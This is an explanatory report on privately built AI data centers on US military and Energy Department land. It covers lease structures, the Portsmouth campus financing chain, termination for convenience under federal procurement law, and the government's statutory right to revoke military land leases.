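# Termination for convenience and step-in rights over privately built AI facilities on government land

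## AI data centers on federal land and who owns what

Since 2025 the United States government has offered private companies long leases on military bases and old nuclear sites, where they may build AI data centers at their own expense. Such a data center is a campus of buildings full of specialized chips, with its own substations and often its own power plant. The government remains the landlord, and at some sites it may also become a customer. Depending on the agreements it has signed, it may be able to end a contract, evict the operator or run the site itself.

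Termination for convenience is the government's right to end a contract even when the other side is not at fault, paying a settlement rather than damages for breach. A step-in right is a contractual right to take over a facility's operation temporarily, usually in an emergency or after a serious failure. Both are long established in public contracting. They matter for AI because some data centers on federal land will serve frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and a government that wanted to stop or control such a company might use its rights as landlord or customer. What those rights allow depends on who owns each part of the facility.

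### Why agencies lease the land

President Joe Biden signed an executive order in January 2025 directing the Defense and Energy Departments to lease federal sites to companies for frontier AI data centers running on renewable energy. President Donald Trump revoked it in July 2025 with an order on faster permits for data centers, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*, but kept the idea of leasing. The new order directs the Defense, Interior and Energy Departments to find sites, streamline environmental reviews and lease land competitively for projects of 100 megawatts or more. One hundred megawatts is roughly the electricity use of 100,000 households, according to CoStar's *Pentagon’s real estate mission*.

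The agencies want different things in return for their land. The Army asks for rent worth at least the land's market value but prefers payment in kind, such as infrastructure on the base, electricity or computing time for the government. The Air Force wants cash. The Energy Department is partly looking for a use for contaminated land. Its Paducah uranium plant in Kentucky shut down in 2013, and the department expects the cleanup to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to the Associated Press report *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (ABC News, 2026).

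Developers on federal land get large tracts, often far from houses and already inside a security perimeter, but it is less clear whether they save any time. Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise on such projects, warn in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* that building there might be too slow and difficult to keep up with the industry's growth. Environmental review still applies, the agency has to weigh its own mission, and the lease gives the government inspection rights that a private landlord would seldom ask for.

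### How a deal is put together

The military usually uses an enhanced use lease, which gives a private builder long-term use of federal land in exchange for rent or services. Under 10 U.S.C. 2667, the military departments can lease property this way if it is "non-excess", meaning that the agency is keeping it but does not need it at present. The Energy Department works under separate statutes, but the basic arrangement is much the same.

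The government keeps title to the land, while the lessee (the company that signs the land lease) finances the facility and owns it during the lease. Under the terms the Army published in November 2026, the lessee must design, finance, build, own and operate the project, then decommission it and restore the land before the lease expires, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). The lessee therefore has to pay to remove the building before the lease ends.

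Few lessees could pay for all this out of their own cash, and lenders ordinarily want a mortgage. Because the government owns the land, a lessee can pledge at most its lease and whatever it has built under it. This is a leasehold mortgage, and the lender loses its security if the lease ends. Stav Gaon, an analyst at the investment bank Academy Securities quoted by CoStar, also says that rents that reset to market value partway through a ground lease have pushed borrowers into distress before, and that rent paid in kind is hard to value.

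A frontier developer may sit further down the chain. The best example is in Pike County, Ohio, at the former Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, where the government once enriched uranium. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is developing a very large campus on and around the old plant. The agreements run like this:

1. The Energy Department controls the plant site and has leased about 189 acres of it to a company named Pike County Portsmouth DC LLC, or PORTS DC, according to the Department of Energy's *CX-270956* (2026), an environmental notice from April. PORTS DC is probably an affiliate of SB Energy, though the link is not certain.
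2. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, mostly with other people's money. In a permitting notice, SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, the company counts more than 25 banks and other lenders behind its projects and expects no federal financing for the data center itself. A draft term sheet from Pike County (2026) ties three payments of $100 million to the closing of construction financing on the first, third and fifth buildings, which suggests that SB Energy will borrow building by building.
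3. OpenAI will rent the finished space for 20 years and start paying as each portion becomes available. The industry directory entry Baxtel's *SB Energy* describes 17 separate leases, one per building, between SB Energy subsidiaries and an OpenAI affiliate.
4. Nvidia will supply all the computing hardware and has guaranteed part of the project. If OpenAI drops its lease and no other tenant turns up, Nvidia will reportedly cover the fall in the site's value up to $105 billion, as Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, relates.

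The chips may be worth more than everything else on the campus, and who owns them is the least settled part of the campus's ownership. Deutscher cites a Wall Street Journal estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars for them. SB Energy (2026) announced that the site would exclusively host Nvidia computing and that OpenAI would be the customer, which leaves open whether OpenAI, Nvidia or a financing company will own the chips. This matters because an eviction would take the land and probably the building from the lessee, but the owner of the chips could in principle move them to another site, if one with enough power exists.

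Nvidia's guarantee covers SB Energy if its tenant leaves, but SB Energy's lenders also need to know whether it would pay if the federal landlord ended the ground lease. According to SiliconANGLE's reading of the prospectus for SB Energy's stock offering, the guarantee applies to 4.25 gigawatts of capacity, and OpenAI must find another guarantor for the rest if Nvidia declines to extend it. The prospectus also lists as a risk that SB Energy is "substantially dependent on OpenAI".

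Much of the Ohio campus is not on federal land. SB Energy's permitting notice puts the data center complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the plant, some fourteen times the area of the federal lease. The Energy Department labels its 189 leased acres "Batch 1", so more federal land may follow. It is unclear which of the 17 planned buildings will stand on federal land, and only those would be directly exposed to the government's rights as landlord.

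### Leasing land and buying computing

A land lease and a contract to buy computing are legally separate, even when the same agency and company sign both. The government is the landlord and receives payment under the lease, but it is the customer and pays the company under the purchase contract. Doran and colleagues distinguish the two by the rules that govern them. When an agency buys services from a data center as an end customer, the Federal Acquisition Regulation and its defense supplement apply, including their clauses on security, audits and incident reports. An enhanced use lease is a real estate transaction under its own statute. Termination for convenience is a feature of the purchase contract, and a lease includes a similar right only if the parties or a statute add one.

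The Air Force keeps its land leases separate from any purchase of computing. According to the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*, the data centers will mainly serve commercial users, the Air Force neither requires nor guarantees any use by its own units, and a unit that wanted to buy computing would negotiate an agreement outside the lease. The Energy Department's offer at Idaho National Laboratory was similar. Mondaq summarizes it as a long-term lease for projects viable without direct government funding, with agreements on data or power services open for discussion.

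The Army's preference for rent in kind blurs the distinction between a lease and a contract to buy computing. If a lessee pays its rent in computing time, the lease obliges it to serve the government, and a failure to deliver that computing could count as a failure to pay rent. The company could then lose the land over a service dispute that would put only its revenue at risk under a purchase contract. How much this matters will depend on the lease terms, which the Army and its chosen developers were still negotiating in May 2026. An Army spokesman told CoStar that month that developers would be free to sell their excess capacity.

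### The projects in December 2026

In its first request, the Army offered land at four bases. In March 2026 it picked Carlyle, an investment firm, for Fort Bliss in Texas, and CyrusOne, a data center operator owned jointly by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, for Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Both selections are conditional and opened exclusive lease negotiations. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) describes the deal as "not yet final".

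In December, the county still listed the Dugway project as conditional, with no final deal between CyrusOne and the Army (Banta 2026, *The Army greenlit a large data center in Tooele County*). Sources conflict on Fort Bliss. *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom* (In These Times, December 2026) says the land is already leased to Carlyle and calls the project one of two "real deals" on military land, on the word of another reporter. The Army's statements in March and May describe only negotiations. The article is also imprecise about Dugway's conditional award, so its Fort Bliss claim needs better support.

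On November 19 the Army asked for proposals at nine more bases, on different terms. The lease runs for 25 years with a possible extension, compared with 50 years in the first round. Every proposal must include a power plant. The Army most prefers hardened, isolated campuses fit for Top Secret work, which makes sense only if government agencies or their contractors will be among the customers. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) lists the nine bases as Blue Grass Army Depot, Pine Bluff Arsenal, Tooele Army Depot, Sierra Army Depot, Fort McCoy, Fort Bragg, Fort Hood, Fort Rucker and Joint Base Lewis-McChord.

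The Air Force first offered land for AI data centers in October 2025, at Arnold, Edwards, Davis-Monthan and Robins Air Force Bases and Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst. In April 2026 it added twelve parcels at three installations in Alaska. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers* identifies the installations as Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, Clear Space Force Station and Eielson Air Force Base.

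The Energy Department chose four sites for private development in July 2025: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah, and Savannah River in South Carolina. A year later it selected the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River for a one-gigawatt data center with about two gigawatts of generation. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) states that the selection "does not constitute a final lease award". At Paducah the department picked Brookfield, an asset manager, to develop and operate the data center, and NextEra Energy to build and own the power supply. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) values the project at more than $100 billion.

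| Site | Private party | Land | Lease term | Reported value | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Bliss (Army) | Carlyle | About 1,384 acres | 50 years | About $2 billion | Conditional selection; one unconfirmed report of a lease |
| Dugway (Army) | CyrusOne | About 1,201 acres | 50 years | About $2 billion | Conditional selection; no final deal |
| Nine more Army bases | None yet | Parcels at each base | 25 years, extendable | – | Proposals due January 18, 2027 |
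| Five Air Force bases | – | Parcels at each base | Up to 50 years | – | Offered October 2025 |
| Three Alaska bases (Air Force) | – | 4,700 acres | Long-term | – | Offered April 2026 |
| Savannah River (Energy) | Amentum | – | Phased | – | Selected for negotiation, July 2026 |
| Paducah (Energy) | Brookfield, NextEra | Part of a 3,550-acre site | – | Over $100 billion | Partners selected, July 2026 |
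| Portsmouth (Energy) | PORTS DC | About 189 acres of federal land | – | – | Leased by April 2026 |

The values are not comparable. *以土地换算力*, a Chinese news report by 李, cites the Financial Times for the $2 billion figures, which are far below the $100 billion for Paducah's 1.8 gigawatts of computing and its power supply. Probably one figure includes the chips and the other does not. That difference would make up most of what the government would owe after a seizure or a broken lease.

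Portsmouth is the only site with good evidence of a signed federal lease. The Department of Energy proposed the lease in November 2025 in *CX-270875* (2025), relying on the Hall Amendment and the department's rules for transferring land at former nuclear sites. By April 2026, the department was treating the lease as done in its notices. Because the department used its own authority, the rule on revoking military leases does not apply.

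No frontier developer is a named lessee of federal land in any of these projects. OpenAI is the only named customer, and OpenAI (2026) gives its long-term needs for "frontier training" as one reason for the deal, alongside demand for its products. OpenAI's lease is with SB Energy, while the government's rights under the land lease run against PORTS DC. If the government ended the land lease, OpenAI would be affected only indirectly, as a tenant whose landlord had lost the land under some of the buildings. Such a tenant normally loses its space when the main lease ends, unless the landowner has promised to let it stay.

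### How a company could lose its facility

Each way of losing a facility depends on a different document or statute, and they leave the company with very different things.

- Its government customer leaves. An agency that buys computing ends the purchase contract, most simply by terminating for convenience. The company loses that revenue and keeps the land, the building and its other customers.
- The agency revokes the land lease though nobody is at fault. For military land the leasing statute requires this right unless the agency decides to leave it out. A landlord can also buy its tenant out: Latitude Media compares the Ohio campus with offshore wind, where the Interior Department has paid developers billions of dollars since March 2026 to give up their federal leases.
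- The agency declares the lessee in default, for instance over unpaid rent or a missed construction date, and ends the lease for cause. The lessee or its lender may have a cure right, which is a set time in which to repair the failure and keep the lease.
- The government takes over. It might run the facility for a while under a step-in clause or an emergency statute, or take ownership through condemnation and pay for it. Here, unlike in an eviction, the aim may be to keep the computers running, with someone else deciding what they run.

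## Termination for convenience of government computing contracts

An agency that buys computing from a data center can terminate for convenience at almost any time if it decides that ending the purchase is in the government's interest. The settlement covers the work done and the cost of stopping, but not the profit the company expected on the remaining work.

### From war supplies to a standard clause

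The power to terminate for convenience began as a way to stop buying war supplies when a war ended. Judge Rader recounts in *Krygoski Construction Company, Inc. v. United States* (1996) that the Army adopted a rule in 1863 allowing its Commissary-General to end food contracts at any time. After the Civil War, the Navy suspended work on machinery it no longer needed and settled with the manufacturer for what was finished. In *United States v. Corliss Steam-Engine Co.* (1876), the Supreme Court upheld the Navy's authority to do this, although the contracts did not provide for it.

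Lawyers disagree about how much the Court decided in *Corliss*. The Congressional Research Service's 2015 overview, *Terminating Contracts for the Government's Convenience*, treats the case as the origin of an inherent right to terminate. Rader reads it more narrowly: ending a contract was still a breach, but the Navy had the authority to settle the claim. The narrower reading seems better, since the case was about a settlement.

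The disagreement matters less now because statutes and regulations have since established the right to terminate. During the First World War, Congress authorized the President to cancel contracts, and the Supreme Court held that contractors had implicitly agreed to this by doing business with the government. Congress passed further statutes on settling canceled contracts in 1919 and 1944. Civilian agencies got an optional termination clause in 1964, and by 1967 their regulations required one in most procurement contracts. Today the requirement is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most executive branch purchasing.

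### Which clause applies

The wording depends on what the agency is buying and how it pays.

| Type of contract | Clause | Basis of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-price, above the threshold for simplified purchases | FAR 52.249-2 | Price of finished work, plus costs and profit on unfinished work |
| Cost-reimbursement | FAR 52.249-6 | Allowable costs, plus part of the fee |
| Commercial products or services | FAR 52.212-4, paragraph (l) | Share of the price, plus charges caused by the termination |

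Computing capacity of a kind that companies also sell to private customers would normally count as a commercial service, so the last row probably applies to most data centers. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *12.403 Termination* (2026) separates the termination of commercial contracts from Part 49, which covers other contracts, because the two sets of clauses are based on different concepts.

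Some of these section numbers are about to change. An executive order of April 2025 called for rewriting the whole regulation. The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes it, began by posting "model deviations", replacement texts that agencies could use before the formal rules were ready. Nearly all agencies adopted them. Schwabe's *Part 12—Acquisition of Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025), a law firm's marked-up comparison, shows that the replacement text moves the instructions for ending commercial contracts from 12.403 to 12.304.

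The formal rules are still pending. The FAR Council proposed its new Part 49 in June 2026 and its new Part 12 in September, but gave no date for final versions, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The council may also move every clause into a new subpart, so that the clause now numbered 52.249-2 would get a number beginning with 52.4. In its June proposal, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), the council states that it leaves substantive termination rights and settlement principles unchanged.

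### The Christian doctrine

A company gains little if the agency omits the termination clause. In *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Army ended a housing project at Fort Polk, Louisiana, when it decided to deactivate the base. The contract had no termination clause, so the builder sued for its lost profits. The Court of Claims held that the clause was part of the contract as a matter of law because the procurement regulations required it. The court described termination for convenience as a "deeply ingrained strand of public procurement policy".

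Under what lawyers now call the Christian doctrine, a court will read an omitted clause into a procurement contract if a regulation makes the clause mandatory and the clause expresses a significant or deeply ingrained procurement policy. The court will do so even if neither side had the clause in mind when it signed.

The doctrine supplies only terms that the procurement regulations require, so it does not clearly apply to "other transactions", the agreements outside the FAR that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. The parties to such an agreement write their own exit terms. In a commercial purchase, the parties may also change some of the standard terms, including the termination paragraph, so an AI company with enough bargaining power could ask for a schedule of termination fees that covers its hardware. If the agency agreed, a court would have less reason to restore the standard wording,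 though it might not uphold a contract that gave up the right to terminate altogether.

### How a termination proceeds

The contracting officer, who has authority to sign and end contracts for an agency, decides whether to terminate a contract for convenience. The regulation does not define "the Government's interest". Courts have accepted many reasons for termination, including that the agency no longer needs the service, wants to do the work itself, has fallen out with the company, or wants to avoid a dispute with Congress.

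1. **Notice.** The officer sends a written notice that specifies which work ends and when. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012), the officer can end the whole contract or only part of it. An agency could therefore give up half its reserved computing and keep the rest, though the company could ask for a higher price on the remainder if its unit costs went up.
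2. **Stopping work.** The company must stop the terminated work immediately, end the related subcontracts and tell the officer about anything it cannot halt at once. This comes before any agreement on money.
3. **Settlement proposal.** The company adds up what it believes the government owes. Under Part 49 it has had a year to do so. The June proposal would cut this to 90 days and would give the company 60 days, instead of 120, to list leftover inventory.
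4. **Negotiation.** The officer and the company try to agree on a sum. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 49.2* calls business judgment, not strict accounting, "the heart of a settlement". If they cannot agree, the officer sets the amount.
5. **Appeal.** The company can challenge the officer's figure before a board of contract appeals within 90 days or in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. Under the Part 49 clauses, a company that missed the deadline for its settlement proposal may lose the right to appeal the amount.

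Lawyers at Covington doubt that the shorter deadline will speed up settlements. A large contractor has to settle with its own suppliers before it knows its costs, and Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes 90-Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026) warns that companies may file rough estimates and so risk liability under the False Claims Act. Commercial contracts have no fixed deadline, but companies holding them have usually aimed for the one-year limit, and contracting officers may now start to expect their proposals within 90 days.

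An appeal can win a company money, but not the return of its contract. Mondaq's *And the OsCDAr Goes To* describes a case from late 2025, *Texas Industrial Security*, in which a company asked the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals to suspend the termination and in effect reinstate its contract. The board answered that it had no power to order this and noted that the Court of Federal Claims could not issue such an injunction under the same statute. A computing company that wanted its contract back would need some other legal ground, such as a constitutional claim, and probably a different court. In the meantime, the agency could move its work elsewhere.

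An agency can often stop buying without terminating the contract. Under an indefinite-quantity contract, it promises to buy only a minimum amount and orders the rest as it goes. The Pentagon's main cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle works this way. Once the agency has bought the minimum, it can stop ordering and owe nothing more. It can also decline to exercise an option for another year, and owes nothing for doing so unless the contract sets a charge.

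The general statute for civilian agencies allows longer commitments, through multiyear contracts of up to five years. The agency must set aside either the full cost or the first year's cost plus the estimated cost of termination. If it cancels between fiscal years, the company can recover no more than a ceiling set in the contract, and that ceiling falls each year. A government customer on these terms would be a much weaker basis for a construction loan than OpenAI, which has committed to renting the Ohio campus for 20 years.

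### What the company is paid

For an ordinary fixed-price contract, if the two sides cannot agree, the officer works out the settlement roughly like this:

*Settlement = price of finished work + cost of unfinished work and preparation + reasonable profit on that cost + cost of settling with subcontractors and preparing the claim − payments already made*

The preparation costs can include training staff and rearranging a plant. The officer pays profit only on work and preparation the company has done. If the company would have lost money on the whole contract, the officer pays no profit and reduces the settlement to reflect the loss. The total, excluding settlement expenses, generally cannot exceed the contract price.

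The commercial formula is shorter:

*Settlement = (share of work performed × contract price) + reasonable charges resulting from the termination − payments already made*

The company can prove those charges from its ordinary business records and does not have to follow the government's cost accounting rules. It cannot recover costs it could reasonably have avoided.

Suppose an agency signs a $400 million commercial contract for computing and ends it when the company has performed 30 percent of the work. The company shows $25 million in reasonable charges, perhaps for canceled power commitments and subcontracts.

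- For the work performed, the agency owes 0.30 × $400 million = $120 million.
- With the termination charges, the total is $120 million + $25 million = $145 million.
- The unperformed work was worth $280 million. If the company expected a 15 percent profit on it, it loses 0.15 × $280 million = $42 million.

If the agency had paid for the work as it progressed, it would already have spent the $120 million, and terminating the contract would cost another $25 million.

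Most of the argument would be about the $25 million. A computing supplier spends heavily on chips and a building at the start and earns the money back over years, so it may have spent far more than 30 percent of its total costs when 30 percent of the work is done. The clause does not specify how much of that spending counts as a charge "resulting from" the termination. *Recommendation 3* of the Section 809 Panel, a commission Congress set up to reform defense purchasing, notes that the government had left the commercial termination wording unchanged for 24 years despite litigation over it.

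The cost principles for other contracts suggest how an officer might assess termination charges. They allow a company to claim the lost value of special equipment, but only if it cannot reasonably use the equipment on other work. AI chips are easy to use on other work while computing is scarce, so a supplier might recover little for them. A hardened hall for Top Secret computing, of the kind the Army prefers at its nine new sites, would be much harder to rent to anyone else, so the termination charges there could be considerably larger.

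The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has found that termination costs alone are generally too small to justify keeping a contract that an agency would otherwise end. This probably holds for computing too, except perhaps where a company has built something to order.

### When a termination becomes a breach

Courts ask whether the officer acted in bad faith or abused the discretion the clause gives. Contractors most readily cite *Torncello v. United States* (1982). The Navy had promised in a maintenance contract to send all its work of a certain kind to one company, though it knew another supplier charged less. It then gave the work to the cheaper supplier. When the company complained, the Navy argued that its failure to place orders amounted to a termination for convenience. The Court of Claims rejected this argument because the Navy was using the clause to escape a promise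 it had never meant to keep.

Three of the six judges would have gone further and allowed a termination only if circumstances had changed since the contract was signed. Under that rule, an agency that simply changed its mind about a computing supplier would often have been in breach. The other three agreed with the result on narrower grounds, which later courts followed.

*Krygoski* (1996) shows how much discretion this leaves the government. The Army Corps of Engineers had hired a company to demolish an abandoned airfield and missile site in Michigan for about $415,000. Asbestos then turned up in the floor tiles. The Corps estimated that removing it would add about $320,000, and the contracting officer decided that such a large change called for a new competition. He ended the contract and asked for new bids. The original contractor bid $1.2 million and lost to a company that bid $443,200.

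The trial court found a breach and awarded the contractor almost $1.5 million, including lost profits. One reason was that the estimate had put the tile to be removed at 36,000 square feet, when there were only about 9,000. The appeals court reversed. It held that the officer had a reasonable basis for the decision when he made it, and that *Torncello* applies only when the government signs a contract with no intention of keeping it. The contractor got its costs, profit on the work it had done and its termination expenses.

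Rader's opinion also lists four factors for deciding whether an officer abused his discretion: whether he acted in bad faith, whether the decision was reasonable, how much discretion he had, and whether he violated a statute or regulation. The clause gives the officer so much discretion that the second and third factors favor the government almost automatically.

*TigerSwan, Inc. v. United States* (2013) is more helpful to contractors. A private security company challenged the termination of its contract, and the Court of Federal Claims let the suit go ahead. The court treated abuse of discretion as a separate ground from bad faith, so a company could challenge an unreasonable decision without showing that an official meant to harm it. But the court was deciding only whether the complaint stated a valid claim, and it did not say how much evidence a company would need to win.

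Bad faith is very hard to prove. Courts presume that officials act in good faith and have asked for "well-nigh irrefragable proof" that they did not. In practice, the company needs clear and convincing evidence, enough to make its claim highly probable, and usually has to show that officials specifically intended to injure it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Government's Broad Power to Terminate Procurement Contracts* (2025). The company has to prove what officials were thinking, mostly from records the government holds. The agency can also usually point to a respectable reason, such as a smaller budget, even if some of its officials disliked the company.

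An agency that changes suppliers to save money risks breaching its contract. In *Sigal Construction Corp. v. General Services Administration* (2010), the agency moved work from its contractor to another company for a better price. The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals called this a breach and awarded the profits that the first company would have made. The price of computing can fall quickly, so an agency might well be tempted to do the same. *Krygoski* suggests that the agency would be safer if it held a new competition because its needs had changed than if it simply moved the work to a cheaper provider. If an agency signed a computing contract to help a developer raise money while already planning to buy elsewhere, the facts would be close to those of *Torncello*.

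If the company proves that the government acted in bad faith or abused its discretion, the termination counts as a breach, and the company can in principle recover the $42 million of lost profit in the example.

### Rulings and new pressure since 2025

The Trump administration's mass terminations of 2025 have produced new tests of the bad-faith standard. The most important so far is *Danziger v. United States*, a suit by people who worked for the US Agency for International Development (USAID) under personal services contracts. The government asked the Court of Federal Claims to dismiss the suit, arguing that the workers had not accused the contracting officer of personal ill will. Judge Tapp (2026) refused in April 2026. The workers had quoted officials who called the agency "a criminal organization" and its staff "radical lunatics", and Tapp held that such statements might be enough to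 show bad faith.

Tapp also rejected the idea that the government escapes liability because a contracting officer was following orders from superiors. This would matter to an AI company if the White House told an agency to end its contract. The company could point to what senior officials had said, even if the officer who signed the notice was indifferent to the company. Tapp added that the government can still be in breach after paying the sums due under the termination clause, and that a company could recover both termination costs and damages if the termination was improper.

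Two other suits survived early challenges in 2026. In one, a supplier is seeking more than $53 million over a fuel contract in Djibouti that the Defense Logistics Agency allegedly ended in bad faith (Setty, *Judge Says $53M DOD Fuel Contract Suit Can Proceed*, 2026). The other concerns a $33 million order for barracks renovation that the Army Corps of Engineers partly ended. The court held that the agency's alleged failure to follow the FAR's procedures could support a claim that its stated reason was a pretext (Bloomberg Government, *Sand Point Can Claim Animus Caused Army Corps Order Termination*, 2026).

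None of these companies or workers has yet won. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the heavy burden of proof comes later, so the rulings do not show that bad faith has become easier to prove. They do make it more likely that officials would have to hand over their emails, which might encourage an agency to settle.

Agencies are using the threat of termination to change contracts. In 2026 the government told agencies to make every effort to add a new clause, FAR 52.222-90, to existing contracts by July 24. If a contractor refused, the contracting officer could consider whether the contract still met the agency's needs, which could lead to termination for convenience, according to Morgan Lewis' *Gov Con Update* (2026). Courts had already accepted a contractor's refusal of a modification as a valid reason to terminate. An agency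 could use the same method to get an AI company to drop a restriction on how the government may use its models, for instance. How well this worked would depend on how much the company wanted the government's business.

### Why the company keeps its site

The fixed-price clause allows the government to terminate "performance of work under this contract". The land lease is a separate agreement that the FAR does not cover. The FAR applies when the government uses appropriated funds to obtain supplies or services by contract, and a military department that leases out a parcel is obtaining neither. If the government terminates the computing contract, the company keeps its site and can sell the capacity to someone else.

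In *Aerolease Long Beach v. United States* (1994), the Court of Federal Claims read a termination for convenience clause into a lease of real property, although such leases are not acquisitions under the FAR. An agency might cite the case to claim the same right over a data center's lease. But the government appears to have been the tenant in *Aerolease*, paying for the use of space, which is much closer to a purchase than leasing out its own land is. Even when the government is the tenant, the General Services Administration, which rents offices for it, often omits the clause and negotiates a right to leave after a fixed number of months. An implied right to evict a company that had paid for its own building would go considerably further than *Aerolease* did.

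Termination for convenience therefore gives the government little leverage over a frontier developer that does not depend on government revenue. If OpenAI sells its models to federal agencies, for example, the agencies can end those contracts, but OpenAI would keep its rented space in Ohio.

### When the rent is paid in computing

The hardest case is a lease in which the lessee pays rent by giving the government computing time, as the Army would like. The government then receives a service it would normally buy under the FAR. No court appears to have decided whether the government could terminate such an arrangement for convenience.

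The lessee would have the better argument if the computing is a form of rent. The leasing statute allows payment in kind, and the agency spends no appropriated money on the computing, so the arrangement does not fit the FAR's definition of an acquisition. The Christian doctrine would then not read a termination clause into the lease, because no procurement regulation would require one. The agency could reply that it is buying computing in exchange for the use of land. A court might find that more persuasive if the computing were worth far more than the land, or if the agency paid cash for computing above a set amount.

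Even if the agency won that argument, it would probably lose the computing, and the lessee would stay on the land. Suppose the lessee pays its rent of $10 million a year in computing time of the same value, under a separate services agreement. If the agency terminates that agreement, the lessee can sell the capacity to another customer and, if the lease provides for it, pay the rent in cash.

A single document covering both the lease and the computing would be riskier for the company, especially if it included the standard FAR clause without limiting it to the services. The agency could then claim the right to end the whole "contract". The company could answer that occupying land is not "work", but a lender would probably not want to rely on that argument. Lenders could avoid the problem by asking for a separate lease and services agreement, with a termination clause only in the services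 agreement and a sentence in the lease stating that the end of the services agreement is not a default.

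## Revoking a federal land lease without fault

A military department that leases out land must normally keep the right to take it back at any time, even if the lessee has done nothing wrong. The department can give up that right if it finds that doing so serves the public interest, and departments have often done so in long leases where a private company was going to build. The Energy Department leases land under different statutes and probably has this right only if the lease includes it.

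### The rule for military land

Under 10 U.S.C. 2667(b)(3), every lease of non-excess military property must let the Secretary revoke it "at any time", unless the Secretary finds that omitting this provision helps national defense or serves the public interest. "The Secretary" means the head of the Army, Navy or Air Force, or the Secretary of Defense for land that a defense agency holds. In practice, more junior officials handle the leases. A deputy assistant secretary must approve any Army lease of real property longer than five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Outleasing and Enhanced Use Leases* (2019).

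The statute puts no conditions on revocation, so the Secretary needs no particular reason and does not have to give notice or pay for what the lessee has built. Revocation can therefore be much harsher than termination for convenience, where the standard clause includes a settlement formula. A lease can add notice and payment terms, but the statute itself offers the lessee only a possible first right to buy, which the department may grant if it revokes the lease in order to sell the property. A data center company on a working base would get little from this, because the department would most likely want to keep the land.

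The same section limits leases to five years unless the Secretary finds that a longer term will promote the national defense or be in the public interest. A 50-year lease without a revocation clause therefore needs two findings, one for its length and one for omitting the clause.

The department can lease land only if the government has no public use for it at the time. Congress dropped this condition in 2000 and restored it in 2008. The condition appears to apply when the department signs the lease, so a military need that arose later would not end the lease by itself. To get the land back, the department would have to revoke the lease, if it had kept the right to do so, or negotiate with the lessee.

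### The emergency clause that Congress removed

Until 1976, every lease under section 2667 also had to be revocable during a national emergency declared by the President. A Secretary who waived the ordinary right to revoke still had this one. Congress removed the requirement in the National Emergencies Act, a broader law limiting presidential emergency powers.

Under the old rule, the Secretary could have revoked almost any data center lease at almost any time, because at least one declared national emergency has been in force continuously since 1979. Today, a declaration of emergency gives the Secretary no extra right under section 2667. A department can still try to negotiate an emergency clause, since the statute lets it set lease terms that promote the national defense. Without that clause, it has to rely on separate emergency statutes.

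### Nine leases under review

The best evidence on how the military uses its power to omit the clause is *Defense Infrastructure* (2011), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The military had 17 enhanced use leases in place at the end of fiscal year 2010. GAO examined nine closely, three from each service, chosen to cover a range of purposes, locations and expected income. It compared the lease documents with the statute as it stood when the parties signed. Because the sample was not random, the results may not hold for the other eight leases.

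Seven of the nine leases lacked a clause allowing the government to revoke at any time. Six of the seven included a statement that omitting the clause served national defense or the public interest, but the lease at Fort Sam Houston in Texas did not. The service could not produce an analysis or other document for any of the seven showing how the Secretary had reached the finding.

The seven leases without the clause all ran for more than five years. The two leases of five years or less, at the Navy's Point Loma and Ventura County bases in California, kept it. Nine leases are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits the reason officials gave GAO, which was that commercial lenders would not finance a project the government might end before they had recovered their money. This reasoning applies more strongly to data centers, since the Air Force requires projects at its first five bases to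 involve at least $500 million in capital spending.

GAO did not treat the missing documents as a violation of section 2667, which requires a finding but does not require anyone to write it down or explain it. It objected that federal internal control standards call for agencies to document such decisions, and that the services had no guidance on how to do so. The Defense Department agreed with all of GAO's recommendations.

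A department can therefore give up a valuable right in a single sentence. A later administration might argue that the sentence was unsupported, but it would be challenging the government's own signed statement on a matter that Congress left to the Secretary's discretion. A court would probably be unsympathetic, especially if a lender had relied on the statement.

GAO calls the missing provision a "termination for convenience clause", which can be confusing. The right comes from the leasing statute, so the procurement rules on settlements and deadlines do not apply to it.

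### Fort Sam Houston

In 2001, the Army leased three large, run-down buildings at Fort Sam Houston to a developer for 50 years. The developer was to turn them into offices and rent them to private tenants. As its share of the rental income, the Army expected to receive services worth about $253 million over the term.

The September 11 attacks came soon afterwards. The Army restricted access to the base, which made the offices harder to rent to private companies. It also moved several of its own organizations there and needed space for them. By 2010 the Army was renting nearly all the finished office space from its own lessee. It had cut its estimate of what it would receive to about $198 million, almost all of it a partial return of the rent it was paying.

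The developer had not renovated one of the three buildings. Army officials considered ending that part of the lease so that they could renovate the building themselves, but told GAO that they probably would not, because early termination could be very expensive without a clause allowing it. They converted an old barracks into offices instead. The Army had recovered some land for a lodging facility in 2008, but it needed the developer to agree to a swap, which left the developer with about five acres more than before.

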